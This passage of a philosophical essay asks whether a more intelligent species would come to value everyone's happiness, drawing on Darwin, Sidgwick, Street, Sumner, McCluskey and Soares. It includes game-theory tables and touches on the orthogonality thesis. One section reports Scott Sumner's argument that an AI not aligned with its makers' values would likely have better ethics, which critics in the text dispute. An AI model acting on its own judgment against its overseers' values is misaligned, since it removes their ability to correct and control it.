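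A creature that feels another's pain has a motive to stop feeling it, but it could do that by breaking the connection instead of by helping, as the settlers could move out of earshot of the growers' cries. Pearce could reply that a mind that broke the connection would know less and so be less intelligent. That reply would make concern for others part of what "intelligence" means, and he grants that people can define "rational" to exclude it. A reader of Pearce's essay also objects that humans understand others by reusing the mental machinery with which they understand themselves, and that a different kind of mind might predict people well without it.

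Access to every point of view would not settle how to weigh them, either. In Pearce and Joy's interview *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), Joy describes Pearce as a lexical negative utilitarian, someone who gives relieving suffering absolute priority over creating happiness. Sinhababu puts pleasure and displeasure on a single continuous scale. The two men have presumably felt much the same range of pleasures and pains, yet introspection has not led them to agree on how much happiness, if any, could make up for an hour of agony.

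### Minds that feel nothing, or feel differently

A more intelligent species might not feel pleasure at all. Pearce accepts that this is possible for a conventional digital computer, which he thinks could fill the universe with bliss or agony without understanding the difference. In a later post on his website, HedWeb (2026), he adds that most possible kinds of experience are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that pleasure and pain arose by chance through natural selection. If so, they might not have evolved elsewhere. Pearce also writes on HedWeb that present AI systems, which he believes feel nothing, show that signals can work without pleasure or pain. Brand's patients ignored signals that did not hurt, but they had human brains, and a creature with a different evolutionary history might respond to a painless warning.

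*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that a mind clever enough to destroy the world would plausibly have to be conscious, and might develop pleasure for the same reasons that we did. It adds that an unfeeling mind might work out that pleasure is desirable, or hear about it from us and want to try it. In the paper's example, many alien species tell us about "shmeasure", a feeling no human has had, and assure us that it is the only thing of real value. The paper argues that fully rational people would try to experience it.

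Perhaps human beings would try shmeasure, but they would do so because they already want good experiences. A machine that wanted only paperclips would be interested in pleasure only if feeling it helped to make paperclips. Rawlette's theory makes the difficulty worse. On her account, a mind that has never felt anything good or bad lacks the concept of something good in itself, so it could not understand us if we told it that pleasure is good in itself. And if the machine could work out from theory alone that pleasure is good, hedonists would no longer need the feeling as evidence and would be relying on the argument from reason again.

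The post also uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Nearly everyone finds this irrational, and the post argues from this that a rational mind's desires must fit what is really good or bad. But the man minds pain on the other six days, and his mistake is to treat identical pains differently depending on the day. A creature that never minds pain is not inconsistent in that way.

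A species that feels pleasure may get it from strange things. Rawlette doesn't think this matters, since human tastes vary too and a pleasure is good whatever causes it. If the beings on some planet enjoyed only stacking stones, they could still learn from that enjoyment that pleasure is good, and conclude that ours is good too.

A species that knew only pleasure would be a harder case. Pearce hopes that people will use technology to replace pain with what he calls "gradients of bliss". He mentions Jo Cameron, whose genetic mutations spare her pain and anxiety, and who thought her mood was normal. A whole species like her, a thousand generations after its ancestors abolished pain, might be very kind. But if creatures learn that agony is bad by feeling it, this species would have lost its best evidence, and its members might understand an injured animal's pain no better than a person blind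 from birth understands red.

### Is happiness the only final good?

A species that recognised the value of happiness might recognise other values too. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people whatever experiences they wanted. Someone floating in its tank would be convinced she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do these things and not only to experience doing them.

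Rawlette thinks a sensible hedonist would usually refuse as well, because people inside the machine could not help anyone outside or do anything if it began to fail. If the machine were perfectly safe and the world no longer needed their help, she thinks plugging in would be a lot less crazy.

Carlsmith describes a version of the experience machine case in which readers' objections are harder to explain as caution. Phoebe is a physicist with a loving family, and she has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in an experience machine without her consent. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one, and leaves behind an unconscious replica that her family will never detect. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain than before, lives among simulated people, and believes false theories of physics. Most readers will think Allan has wronged her, and they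 can object that he acted against her declared wishes even if they aren't worried that the machine will break down.

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, describes a milder choice. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day provide the joy of scientific discovery, and that real research would not be able to compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He wants both a real discovery and someone to enjoy it, and he values other things for their own sake too, including art, love, freedom and friendship. He also argues that if people wanted only their own happiness, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anyone else's, except as a way to get a warm glow. So anyone who values general happiness as an end wants something beyond her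 own feelings.

Moore went further and argued that some things are good even if nobody ever experiences them. In *Principia Ethica* he compared a beautiful world of mountains, sunsets and stars with a world that is one heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist even if nobody ever saw either. Yudkowsky would disagree, since he sees no value in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room. Moore himself later doubted, in *Ethics* (1912), that anything could be good in itself without containing some feeling. The example of the two worlds is the least convincing of these, because a reader who pictures the beautiful world is already imagining looking at it.

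Sinhababu accepts that such cases make hedonism seem wrong. He expects it to keep seeming wrong even to hedonists, as an optical illusion persists after we know the truth. But he thinks the intuition that Allan wronged Phoebe comes from the same kind of process that let the Greeks enjoy the story of Telemachus, and that we should not rely on it. He claims that we have no trustworthy evidence that freedom and knowledge have value of their own, though he does not claim to know that they have none.

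This reply depends on our having better evidence that pleasure is good than that freedom is. If we can tell by introspection that pleasure is good, Sinhababu is entitled to trust introspection over our feelings about Phoebe. But if Carlsmith is right, we can tell by introspection only that pleasure is pleasant, and the belief that we should promote it is another moral intuition. Hedonists could still argue that this intuition is unusually strong, but they could not reject all the others just for being moral intuitions.

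The answer would matter to anyone living alongside a more intelligent species. If happiness were that species' only final end, it might treat all of humanity as Allan treated Phoebe. Pearce allows that a full-spectrum superintelligence might rearrange a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", and he does not mention getting the person's consent.

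## The argument from moral learning and cooperation

Scott Sumner sees a historical pattern in which more intelligent agents have been more ethical, and he is cautiously optimistic that it will continue when artificial minds become smarter than humans. He made this case in 2025 in a conversation with the AI researcher Nate Soares at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers. He defended it again in Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a debate with Liron Shapira, who campaigns to warn people that AI could cause human extinction. J. Storrs Hall had already argued in *Beyond AI* that humans became better because they became smarter, and that machines would go further in the same direction.

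If this argument is right, a species could come to care about everyone's happiness without proving Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence or finding goodness in a feeling. Its members would argue, trade and notice their mistakes, and each generation would build on what earlier ones had learned.

### Moral progress without moral facts

Sumner thinks we can talk of moral progress without assuming moral realism, although realism seems necessary because progress has to be towards something. He relies on Rorty, who held that aiming at truth is no different in practice from aiming at beliefs we can justify (Erraticus, *Rortian Liberalism and the Problem of Truth*, 2021).

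Sumner applied this idea to physics in a 2009 blog post, *Are the laws of physics mere social conventions?* Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted their movements better than anything before it. Copernicus, Kepler, Newton and Einstein each replaced an earlier model, and Sumner doubts that Einstein's is final. He argues that we can say only that the later theories are more useful, because nobody can step outside human knowledge to compare a theory with reality. He thinks ethics has developed similarly, through a mixture of innate intuition, culture and reason, and that wise people gradually convinced everyone else that slavery and wars of aggression were bad. He therefore considers moral beliefs social conventions, but not "mere" ones, because he ranks them among civilisation's most important achievements.

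Sumner says that moral beliefs can contain predictions. Someone who wrote a novel like *Uncle Tom's Cabin* might have hoped to change how readers felt about slavery, and predicted that acting on the new feeling would make them feel better about their society. In a later Econlib post, *Individual truths, democratic truths, expert truths, and market truths*, he suggests that the best way to find out whether eating meat is immoral would be to let people bet on whether the United States will have banned it by 2100. He is more confident that people will still condemn murder in 2119 than that physicists will still accept today's quantum mechanics.

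Several readers of the Econlib post objected. The economist David Henderson replied that such a market could estimate the chance of a ban but couldn't show what is moral. Another reader called the reasoning circular, since people will ban meat because they think it immoral, and it is immoral because people will think so. Sumner answered that there is no meaningful difference between saying "X is immoral" and "I regard X as immoral". He still forms his own opinions and votes on them, because the wisdom of a crowd depends on its members judging independently. But when he looks at his own opinions as an outsider would, he expects the majority to be right more often than he is.

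The circle matters less for predicting what another species would value. If a thousand years of argument would lead its members to care about everyone who can feel, the answer to the question is yes, whether or not they had discovered a fact. But it is unclear why argument would lead them there. A bad theory of the planets fails when Mars is not where it predicted, whereas a bad moral convention usually fails because the people it hurts complain, resist or persuade others to help them. If the settlers' convention hurts only the moss growers, and the growers cannot make themselves heard, the settlers may never learn that it is bad. A betting market among settlers would not help, since it would forecast only what settlers will think.

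Rorty gives little reason to expect different species to agree. George Scialabba writes in *Why giving up Truth could save democracy* that Rorty thought careful reasoning could not ground any particular moral ideal and based his politics on solidarity instead. Solidarity depends on whom people have come to see as one of their own. A species with a different history might refine its conventions for as long as humans have and never extend them to the growers.

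### The machine that rejects its makers' values

In the debate with Shapira, Sumner claims that an AI that is not aligned with its makers' values would probably have better ethics than one that is. Suppose Nazis had built two intelligent machines, and only one shared their values as they intended. Sumner expects the other machine to have more empathy for Jews. Our own culture is probably making moral mistakes too, and a wiser AI might correct them.

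Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks this is partly right but probably depends on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. A Nazi might believe that nobody should harm innocent people, and that Jews are guilty of conspiring against Germany. A machine that started from his beliefs could discover that there was no conspiracy and conclude that the persecution was wrong. But a Nazi who hates Jews simply for being Jews, and who has no principle that conflicts with his hatred, has made no factual mistake for the machine to correct.

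The comparison also sets a very low standard. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would not share Nazi values either, and it would treat Jews better than the Nazi machine would, until killing everyone helped it calculate more decimals of pi. Sumner could therefore be right that the unaligned machine would be an improvement, even if it didn't care about anyone's happiness.

### Education and the scientists under Hitler

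The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening human empathy and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. Anyone who believed that intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, he says, would have to wish ignorance on everyone with different values. He admits that ignorance would sometimes have been better, and would prefer that A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how.

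Aaronson thinks a brilliant mind with bad goals is possible but hard to produce, because something normally has to force intelligence and good goals apart. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. He jokingly replaces the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", since "orthogonal" means at right angles. He claims only that such minds are improbable, so imagining one does not refute him.

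Aaronson's main historical evidence is the Second World War. He says the professors who supported Nazi Germany were mostly mediocrities who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideology. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had Einstein's fellow refugees and most of the other great scientists of the time, and he thinks they won partly because their better morals attracted cleverer people. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, grants that intellectual ability seems to have helped the scientists see what was wrong with Nazism, but denies that a superintelligent machine would have to change its goals after seeing the same thing.

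The example is weaker than it looks, because many of the scientists who left had no choice. The Nazi government began removing Jewish scholars from the universities in April 1933. Those scholars' opposition to Hitler doesn't show that intelligence made them impartial, since a selfish person in their position would have opposed him too. Planck and Hilbert are better evidence, because neither was Jewish. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who weren't Jewish either and had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler from the 1920s. The more moral side also didn't win alone, since Stalin's Soviet Union did much of the fighting.

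The war does show that persecution can weaken the government that carries it out. Germany drove out physicists who then helped its enemies, and a government that cared only about power would have had good reason to keep them. The same government murdered disabled people and lost no comparable advantage by doing so. Self-interest could therefore have given it a reason to spare its physicists but not its disabled citizens.

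Education might also make people behave better without changing what they want. One reader of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* objects to Aaronson that people often fail to cooperate because they are stupid, not only because they are evil. Two neighbouring villages that ruin a shared fishing ground may each want only plenty of fish. If they learn how fish breed, they can agree on limits and both catch more. An observer would see greedy villages become considerate, even though what each village wants has not changed.

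### Who would be included

McCluskey's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (Bayesian Investor, 2025) divides Sumner's argument into two claims. One is that cooperative agents will dominate the world, partly because their ethics are at least as advanced as ours. McCluskey gives this a probability of more than 90%. Economists have good evidence of a trend towards cooperation, including rising incomes and longer lives, and he sees a similar trend in evolution, where single cells combined to form animals and plants.

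McCluskey is much less sure of the other claim, that these agents will cooperate with human beings. People often cite the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts, but they measure that growth by their present moral standards. Even if those standards were only a fashion, history would still look like steady progress toward them. McCluskey adds that no one would want the circle to grow without limit, since we aren't likely to include pet rocks.

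McCluskey suggests looking at how humans treat cats and chickens, whose mental abilities are very different from ours. Many cats live in comfort with people who love them, while farmers keep chickens in crowded sheds. People mostly know the moral case against factory farming, but he thinks cost influences their behaviour more than improvements in ethical insight do. His impression is that rising human intelligence has not improved the treatment of either animal, though growing wealth has helped a little. If he is right, a very rich species might be kind to humans because kindness would cost it almost nothing, and become less kind if the cost rose.

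People treat cats better than chickens, which is hard to explain by the animals' intelligence or capacity to suffer. A likelier reason is that people enjoy cats' company and like to eat chicken. McCluskey also thinks that people are sometimes kind to animals to show others that they are cooperative. Caring for a dog is a better signal than caring for an octopus, because a dog can show gratitude and other people are more likely to notice. He sees no obvious reason why superintelligent machines would use such signals among themselves.

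Being loved would not guarantee good treatment either. McCluskey notes that during his lifetime parents have increasingly stopped children from wandering on their own, almost as if the children were zoo animals whose keepers put safety before happiness. He can imagine an AI treating humans the same way. The parents do care about their children, so this example concerns the kind of care a stronger species would give, while the chicken example raises the more basic possibility that it would not care at all.

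One reader thinks McCluskey is still too optimistic. People who deal with animals evolved as social creatures, and many grew up with pets and stories about talking animals. A mind without that background might see less in common with us than we see in a chicken, so the reader is not reassured by the human trend. Another reader, commenting on a forum copy of the post, objects that intelligence is not a single ability and that we can't infer the morals of present AI systems from those of humans. Another kind of mind may surpass us in abilities other than the ones that grew alongside human ethics.

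### When cooperation pays

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows why McCluskey's two claims can come apart. Imagine two equally strong species that trade once a year. Each can deliver the goods it promised or cheat by sending worthless ones. The table gives the first species' gain each year, and the other species faces the same choice:

| | The partner delivers | The partner cheats |
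|---|---|---|
| The species delivers | 3 | 0 |
| The species cheats | 5 | 1 |

Two selfish species would cheat if they traded only once, just as the egoists kept their 10 units. Trading every year changes this, because a species that cheats can lose future trade. Suppose each species delivers until the other cheats, and then cheats forever.

Let *w* be the weight a species gives to next year's gain compared with this year's. It is lower if the species is impatient or if the trade may soon end. If a species values a guaranteed gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year, and sees an 80% chance that trade will continue, its *w* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The gain in the year after that has a weight of *w*², and so on.

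A species that always delivers can expect 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). If it cheats, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that delivering is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a weight of 0.8, delivering is worth 15 and cheating only 9, but with a weight of 0.4, delivering is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. A species that is good at planning may care more about later years, so intelligence could help selfish species cooperate. It doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each species expects the other to cheat every year, neither gains by being the only one to deliver.

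Now replace the strong partner with the moss growers. In the first year the settlers take the moss without paying, and gain 5. The growers then try to hide their crop, but they are too weak to hide much or to fight back, so the settlers gain 4 in every later year. Honest trade would still bring them 3. The 1 in the condition becomes a 4:

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2.

No weight can meet this condition, because *w* cannot be more than 1. A weight of 2 would mean caring twice as much about next year as about this one. The settlers gain more from theft than from honest trade in every year, so giving more weight to the future only increases the advantage of theft. Over the whole future, theft is worth 3 more than honest trade with a weight of 0.5, and 11 more with a weight of 0.9.

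The growers would be safer if they could hide enough moss to make theft less profitable. If this held the settlers' later gains from theft to 2 a year, the settlers would do at least as well by trading honestly at any weight of two-thirds or more. If those gains were 2.5 a year, the weight would have to be at least 0.8, and at 3 a year no weight below 1 would be enough. Selfish settlers will therefore trade fairly only if the growers can bring the later yearly gain from theft below the yearly gain from trade.

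Other strong species might protect the growers by refusing to deal with thieves. If the settlers lost 2 units a year in trade elsewhere because of their theft, their later gains would fall from 4 to 2, and honesty would again be in their interest at a weight of two-thirds. But the other species would need a reason to refuse. The settlers rob only those who cannot retaliate, so a partner that can retaliate has little to fear from them. It might still worry about becoming weak one day, which is close to the motive that Van Belle calls recurprocity. Or it might care about the growers, but that assumes the concern the model was supposed to explain.

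### From cooperation to concern

Settlers who already valued general happiness would behave differently. Suppose the growers get 3 units a year from honest trade and nothing when the settlers steal. If both groups count equally, honest trade produces 6 units a year, while theft produces 5 in the first year and 4 in each later year. The settlers would trade honestly whatever weight they gave to the future, even though the growers could do nothing to them.

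The settlers might also trade honestly without caring about the growers as much as themselves. With a *w* of 0.8, they would be indifferent between honest trade and theft if they gave each unit of the growers' happiness 40% of the weight they give their own, and would trade honestly if they gave it any more. Years of fair dealing with a helpless neighbour would therefore be evidence that the settlers cared about that neighbour, or feared someone who did, but would not show that they were impartial.

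Cooperation can still help create concern for others. Human beings probably came to feel sympathy partly because their ancestors depended on relatives and on partners who returned favours. People now also feel it for a sick cat that will never repay them. If natural selection gives a species warm feelings instead of a rule for calculating advantage, those feelings can extend to creatures with nothing to offer. This is the best version of Sumner's argument for a "yes" because it explains how a useful habit could lead a species to value something as an end in itself.

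But the explanation depends on the feelings, and intelligence might make them less necessary. Ancestors may have done well to be kind to many strangers because they could not reliably tell which ones would matter to them later. A species that could predict exactly who would retaliate, and when, could be just as successful by treating each partner only as well as it had to.

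## Darwin's bees and the view that morality depends on the species

If concern for others comes from feelings that natural selection gave a species, a species with different feelings may end up with a different morality. Darwin drew this conclusion in the fourth chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871; second edition 1874). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would very probably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours, though not necessarily the same conscience as ours.

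Darwin was partly answering Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently but said in 1869 that it could not explain the human mind or human morality. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, points out that most earlier writers had traced moral feelings to self-interest. Darwin instead traced them to the social instincts, especially the affection between parents and children. A mother who feeds her child already wants something for the child's sake, so on this account a species does not have to start out selfish and reason its way to caring about others.

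### How an animal acquires a conscience

Darwin described four steps. A social animal begins with instincts that make it enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and help them, though only within its own group. As its intellect develops, it starts to remember what it did and why. Once the animals have language, the group can tell its members how to behave, and sympathy makes them care about praise and blame. Habit then strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the group.

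Memory turns an instinct into a conscience. Hunger is strong only briefly and is hard to recall vividly after a meal, while the wish for companionship is always there. An animal that snatches food from a friend will later remember the theft, hardly feel the hunger that caused it, and still want the friend's company.

Swallows and house-martins are a harsher case because they sometimes migrate in autumn while their young are still in the nest. Darwin cites a naturalist who examined 36 nests late in the autumn and found dead young in twelve and unhatched eggs in eight. The urge to migrate overpowers the mother's attachment for a few weeks and then fades. If she had a human memory, she would picture the chicks she had left behind after she arrived in the south, when she no longer felt the urge that had made her go. Darwin thought an animal in this position would feel that it ought to have followed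 the other impulse.

Intelligence matters in this account because an animal that cannot remember its choices cannot regret them. A better memory leads the animal to judge its conduct by the lasting instincts it already has, without giving it new ones. Those instincts depend on how its ancestors lived.

Through language, people can teach one another to feel that almost anything is right or wrong. Darwin mentions a report of an Indian Thug, a member of a gang that robbed and strangled travellers, who sincerely regretted that he had not killed as many as his father. Historians now doubt much of what the British wrote about the Thugs, but the story illustrates Darwin's point. The man's conscience worked in the usual way, but the people around him had taught him to approve of murder.

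### The bees and their critics

Worker bees are female, and they kill their brothers, the drones, when the hive no longer needs them for mating. Queens kill daughters that could become rival queens. Darwin imagined human beings reared in exactly the same conditions as hive bees. He had hardly any doubt that unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would interfere. These people would have a conscience as real as ours. A sister who spared her brother out of pity might later feel ashamed of having put a passing feeling before the good of the hive.

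"Reared" is misleading here, because children brought up in a hive would still have human instincts. The example requires people whose ancestors had lived like bees long enough for natural selection to change what they felt. Darwin compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, which various animals have, though they admire very different things.

Two readers objected to the bees in 1872, and Darwin answered both in a note to the second edition. One was Sidgwick, who was sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question", meaning the problem of a community with more members than it can feed. Darwin replied that, judging by the customs of many peoples he called savages, humans had solved the problem by killing baby girls, by letting a woman have several husbands, and by promiscuity. He therefore doubted that an intelligent bee's method would be milder.

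This reply only partly answers the objection. Darwin was describing what people had done, while Sidgwick was predicting what a bee would want after thinking about it. Later in the same chapter Darwin wrote that people came to reject harmful customs as they learned to trace the distant consequences of their actions, and a bee might do the same.

But Sidgwick was also assuming that the bee would want a milder solution. A clever worker might realise that if the queen laid fewer drone eggs, there would be fewer brothers to kill. She would look for such a method if the killing troubled her, or if it took the hive too much effort. If killing drones is easy and she considers it a sacred duty, she has no reason to want a milder solution, however good she is at finding one.

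Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer who campaigned for women's rights and against experiments on animals, was more alarmed. She thought the example reversed the principles of social duty, and that Darwin's theory, if generally accepted, would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin took her to mean that a bee who did her duty would injure individuals. He answered that bees have these instincts because they benefit the community, which she had overlooked. He also hoped that few people's belief in the permanence of virtue depended on so little.

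Darwin's answer explains why the workers would feel bound to kill their brothers, but not whether they would be right to. Cobbe wanted to know why anyone should obey a conscience that merely reflects what helped their ancestors' communities survive, and Darwin did not say. She also predicted that believing his theory would make people worse. The theory could be true even if it did, and the bad effects are hard to find. Most biologists now accept that moral feelings evolved, and people still keep promises.

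### The good of the hive and the happiness of the bees

Darwin defended the bees by appealing to the good of the community, which he thought should be the standard of morality rather than general happiness. He took this good to mean as many healthy, vigorous individuals as possible. This standard can conflict with happiness, for example in a hive with too little honey.

Suppose 900 intelligent worker bees and 100 drones have enough honey to keep 900 bees in full health through the winter. If all 1,000 share it, they will all survive but be slightly weak. Suppose also that a well-fed winter gives a bee 10 units of happiness, and a winter on short rations gives it 9.5.

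| | Workers' happiness | Drones' happiness | Total happiness | Bees in full health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workers kill the drones | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 900 |
| All the bees share the honey | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 | 0 |

The workers should kill the drones if they want as many bees as possible in full health, but share the honey if they want everyone to be happy. Sharing makes total happiness 500 units higher, even before we count the pain of the killing. It remains better as long as a bee on short rations has more than 9 units. Workers who wanted only their own happiness would also kill the drones, and would gain 450 units by doing so.

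Darwin might not have approved of the killing, and he acknowledged that his definition of the general good would need some limits in political ethics. But in this hive the general good differs from general happiness, and his standard as he stated it favours the killing.

Sidgwick thought the standard was wrong for human beings as well. He argued that if a good condition means only the ability to survive and multiply, then a high birth rate outweighs the finest moral and intellectual qualities. Old, simple species would even seem better than recent ones, because they have already survived for so long. Darwin's definition also requires individuals to have "all their faculties perfect", and Sidgwick noticed that "perfect" brings in some further idea of what is good. He agreed that a society must survive before it can live well, but he thought happiness was what made one way of living better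 than another.

A few pages after recommending the general good, Darwin described how morality develops beyond it. As small tribes unite into nations, he wrote, "the simplest reason" would tell each person to extend his sympathy to fellow citizens he has never met. After that, only an "artificial barrier" would keep his sympathy from reaching people of all nations and races. Kindness to animals came last, as sympathy grew more tender and spread to every being that can feel. He called disinterested love for all living creatures the noblest attribute of man.

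Darwin's theory of where conscience comes from suggests that another species might never care about general happiness, but his history of human sympathy suggests that it might. Someone who aims at a healthy and numerous community has little reason to nurse a dying stranger or feed a lame dog. Darwin saw this, since he included disabled people and "other useless members of society" among those to whom sympathy had spread. He also thought that kindness to animals had probably taken hold through habit, teaching and example, with little or no contribution from success in the struggle for life.

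We could try to combine them by supposing that natural selection gives a species sympathy for its own group and that reason then extends it beyond the group. This works fairly well for human beings, although Darwin admitted that people take a very long time to see those who look or live differently as fellow creatures. It works less well for the bees. A thoughtful worker might conclude that bees in other hives matter as much as those in her own, yet still have no concern for drones in any hive. She would then feel a duty to help the neighbouring hives, which in autumn could include helping them kill their drones.

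The worker bee would not be applying a double standard either. If someone asked why drones don't count, she could answer that any bee who eats without working should die, and accept the same treatment for herself when she can no longer fly. Darwin's "simplest reason" can extend existing sympathy, but the worker feels none for drones.

### Could the bees be mistaken?

A moral realist can say that the workers are wrong to kill their brothers, whatever they feel. But the workers are as certain of their duty as we are of ours, and natural selection would explain both convictions. The philosopher Sharon Street based an argument against realism on this kind of comparison in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

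Street begins by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what human beings value. Almost everyone thinks they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and creatures who acted that way left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions or social insects, we would have found other things worth doing. A realist must therefore explain how moral truths relate to the pressures that formed our feelings.

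If evolution's influence on our moral beliefs is unrelated to moral truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence if those beliefs were true. Street compares letting evolution shape them to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The other possibility is that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths, which Street thinks is a poor scientific hypothesis. Parents who cared for their children raised more of them, and that explains why the attitude spread whether or not there is any moral truth about children.

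Street concludes that what is valuable for a creature depends on what that creature values. Bees could still make moral mistakes on this view. If a worker hated all needless pain but had never noticed that drones feel it, she would be wrong by her own standards to kill them cruelly. But if nothing she valued counted against the killing, she would not be overlooking anything.

Sidgwick had answered a simpler argument of this kind in the 1870s. He said that all our faculties evolved, so if we distrusted moral beliefs merely because they evolved, we would also have to distrust the reasoning that led us to accept evolution. His reply does not refute Street's argument, which depends on what natural selection favours. An animal that misjudges the distance to a cliff edge may fall off, so selection favours accurate eyesight. But a worker bee who is wrong about whether drones matter is not harmed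 by her mistake, and it may even help her hive.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of Street's case against ordinary moral beliefs, but they exempt equal concern for everyone. They think evolution would not have favoured such concern, so people must have reached it by reasoning. If they are right, a superior bee should be able to reach it too, and Sidgwick's prediction about her seems much more plausible.

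This inference is too hasty, because evolved sympathy already extends to a sick cat that will never repay it. Darwin explains universal sympathy similarly, as group feeling that teaching and example have spread beyond the group. People may have used reason to extend their sympathy, but on his account they began with sympathy, and a species that began with a different feeling might use reason to extend that instead.

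Kahane objects that evolution explains our belief that suffering is bad just as easily as it explains our partiality, and this objection also applies to the bees. Suppose the worker becomes convinced that everyone's good counts equally. She still has to decide what is good for a drone. If her instincts tell her that the best life for any bee is one of use to a hive, and that a useless life is worse than none, she may kill him and still be impartial. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need her to recognise that his suffering is bad. They could say she knows this from her own pain, but then they would be relying on the argument from feeling, and she would still need a reason to care about pain that isn't hers.

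### What recent writers expect of other species

Nate Soares, the AI researcher who debated Sumner, has tried to estimate what alien species would do with the future. He imagines picking an evolved species at random and letting it arrange a region of the universe the way it would want to if it knew more and thought faster. He is asking what a species would value after much reflection, which is close to asking how greater intelligence would change its values.

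Soares expects the result to be much better than an empty universe. He thinks humans would find most such regions fairly good or unremarkable, and that terrible ones would be rare. The very best and very worst would probably come from conscious species, but he doubts that many advanced species are conscious. If his ideas about consciousness contain no huge mistake, he puts the odds against it at between two to one and three to one. He gives about a one in four chance that they do contain such a mistake. He calls his figures rough and unstable. They are guesses from a single example, since humans are the only technological species anyone has studied.

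Soares guesses that most aliens would not be glad to meet us, and that many would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker. He expects a smaller number to be friendly. His reasons are more useful than his numbers. He thinks human concern became wide because of three features of our ancestors' lives, none of which is a form of intelligence. They depended on people outside their families, they were too stupid to calculate exactly how much each act of kindness would benefit them, and they changed too fast for natural selection to narrow their concern again.

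Soares describes a species of ant-people who long to kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who keep the peace only because humans are well armed. He expects humans would grow fond of them anyway, and would want to protect any weaker species the ant-people threatened. He takes this as a sign that concern for all kinds of minds is a human value and not a universal one. He hopes some aliens share it, but he does not think the ant-people would acquire it by becoming more intelligent.

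Even humans may not agree about what to want for everyone. In an essay about AI and control of the future, Carlsmith considers the hope that people would come to share the same values if they reflected long enough. He thinks this is a strong and convenient assumption that still needs a defence.

Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several railway lines near San Francisco share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then separate and end far apart. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because both built their theories to fit such familiar cases. They might agree about very little if they had to decide what to do with a galaxy. Even classical and negative utilitarians, who read the same blogs and think in much the same style, might disagree. Classical utilitarians would fill the galaxy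 with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty because nothing would suffer there.

Reflection might not make differing values converge. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an artificial mind's false beliefs will lead to failed predictions, but that nothing similar corrects its goals. Carlsmith asks why this should be any less true of human beings. He also points out that much of what people want is for themselves or their families. If Bob wants Bob to flourish and Sally wants Sally to flourish, both can think as clearly as possible and still want different things.

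If human beings don't agree despite their similar bodies and brains and common ancestry, there is even less reason to expect agreement from a species that shares none of these. But Carlsmith is asking whether people agree so closely that one would be content to let another redesign the universe. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips. Two species could disagree about the best use of a galaxy and still both want an injured animal to stop hurting. His doubts therefore count heavily against the idea that all intelligent minds reach a single complete morality, but less heavily against the idea that many of them would value everyone's happiness as an end.

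In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, gives intelligence a larger part in forming values. He argues that living things have values because they have to keep themselves alive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using taste as a substitute for natural selection, because it avoids the poison instead of dying from it. A more intelligent animal can look at a thorn bush, imagine the pain of touching it and walk round the bush. More intelligent organisms can distinguish more kinds of good and bad conditions, so their values become more complex along with their knowledge. Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values and knowledge together from human writing.

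A more complex set of values need not be a kinder one. Heylighen thinks that natural selection promotes selfishness and that an organism sees others primarily as rivals. He believes AI systems have no drive to dominate because they did not evolve by competing for resources. An alien species presumably did, so his argument gives some reason to worry that it would have such a drive.

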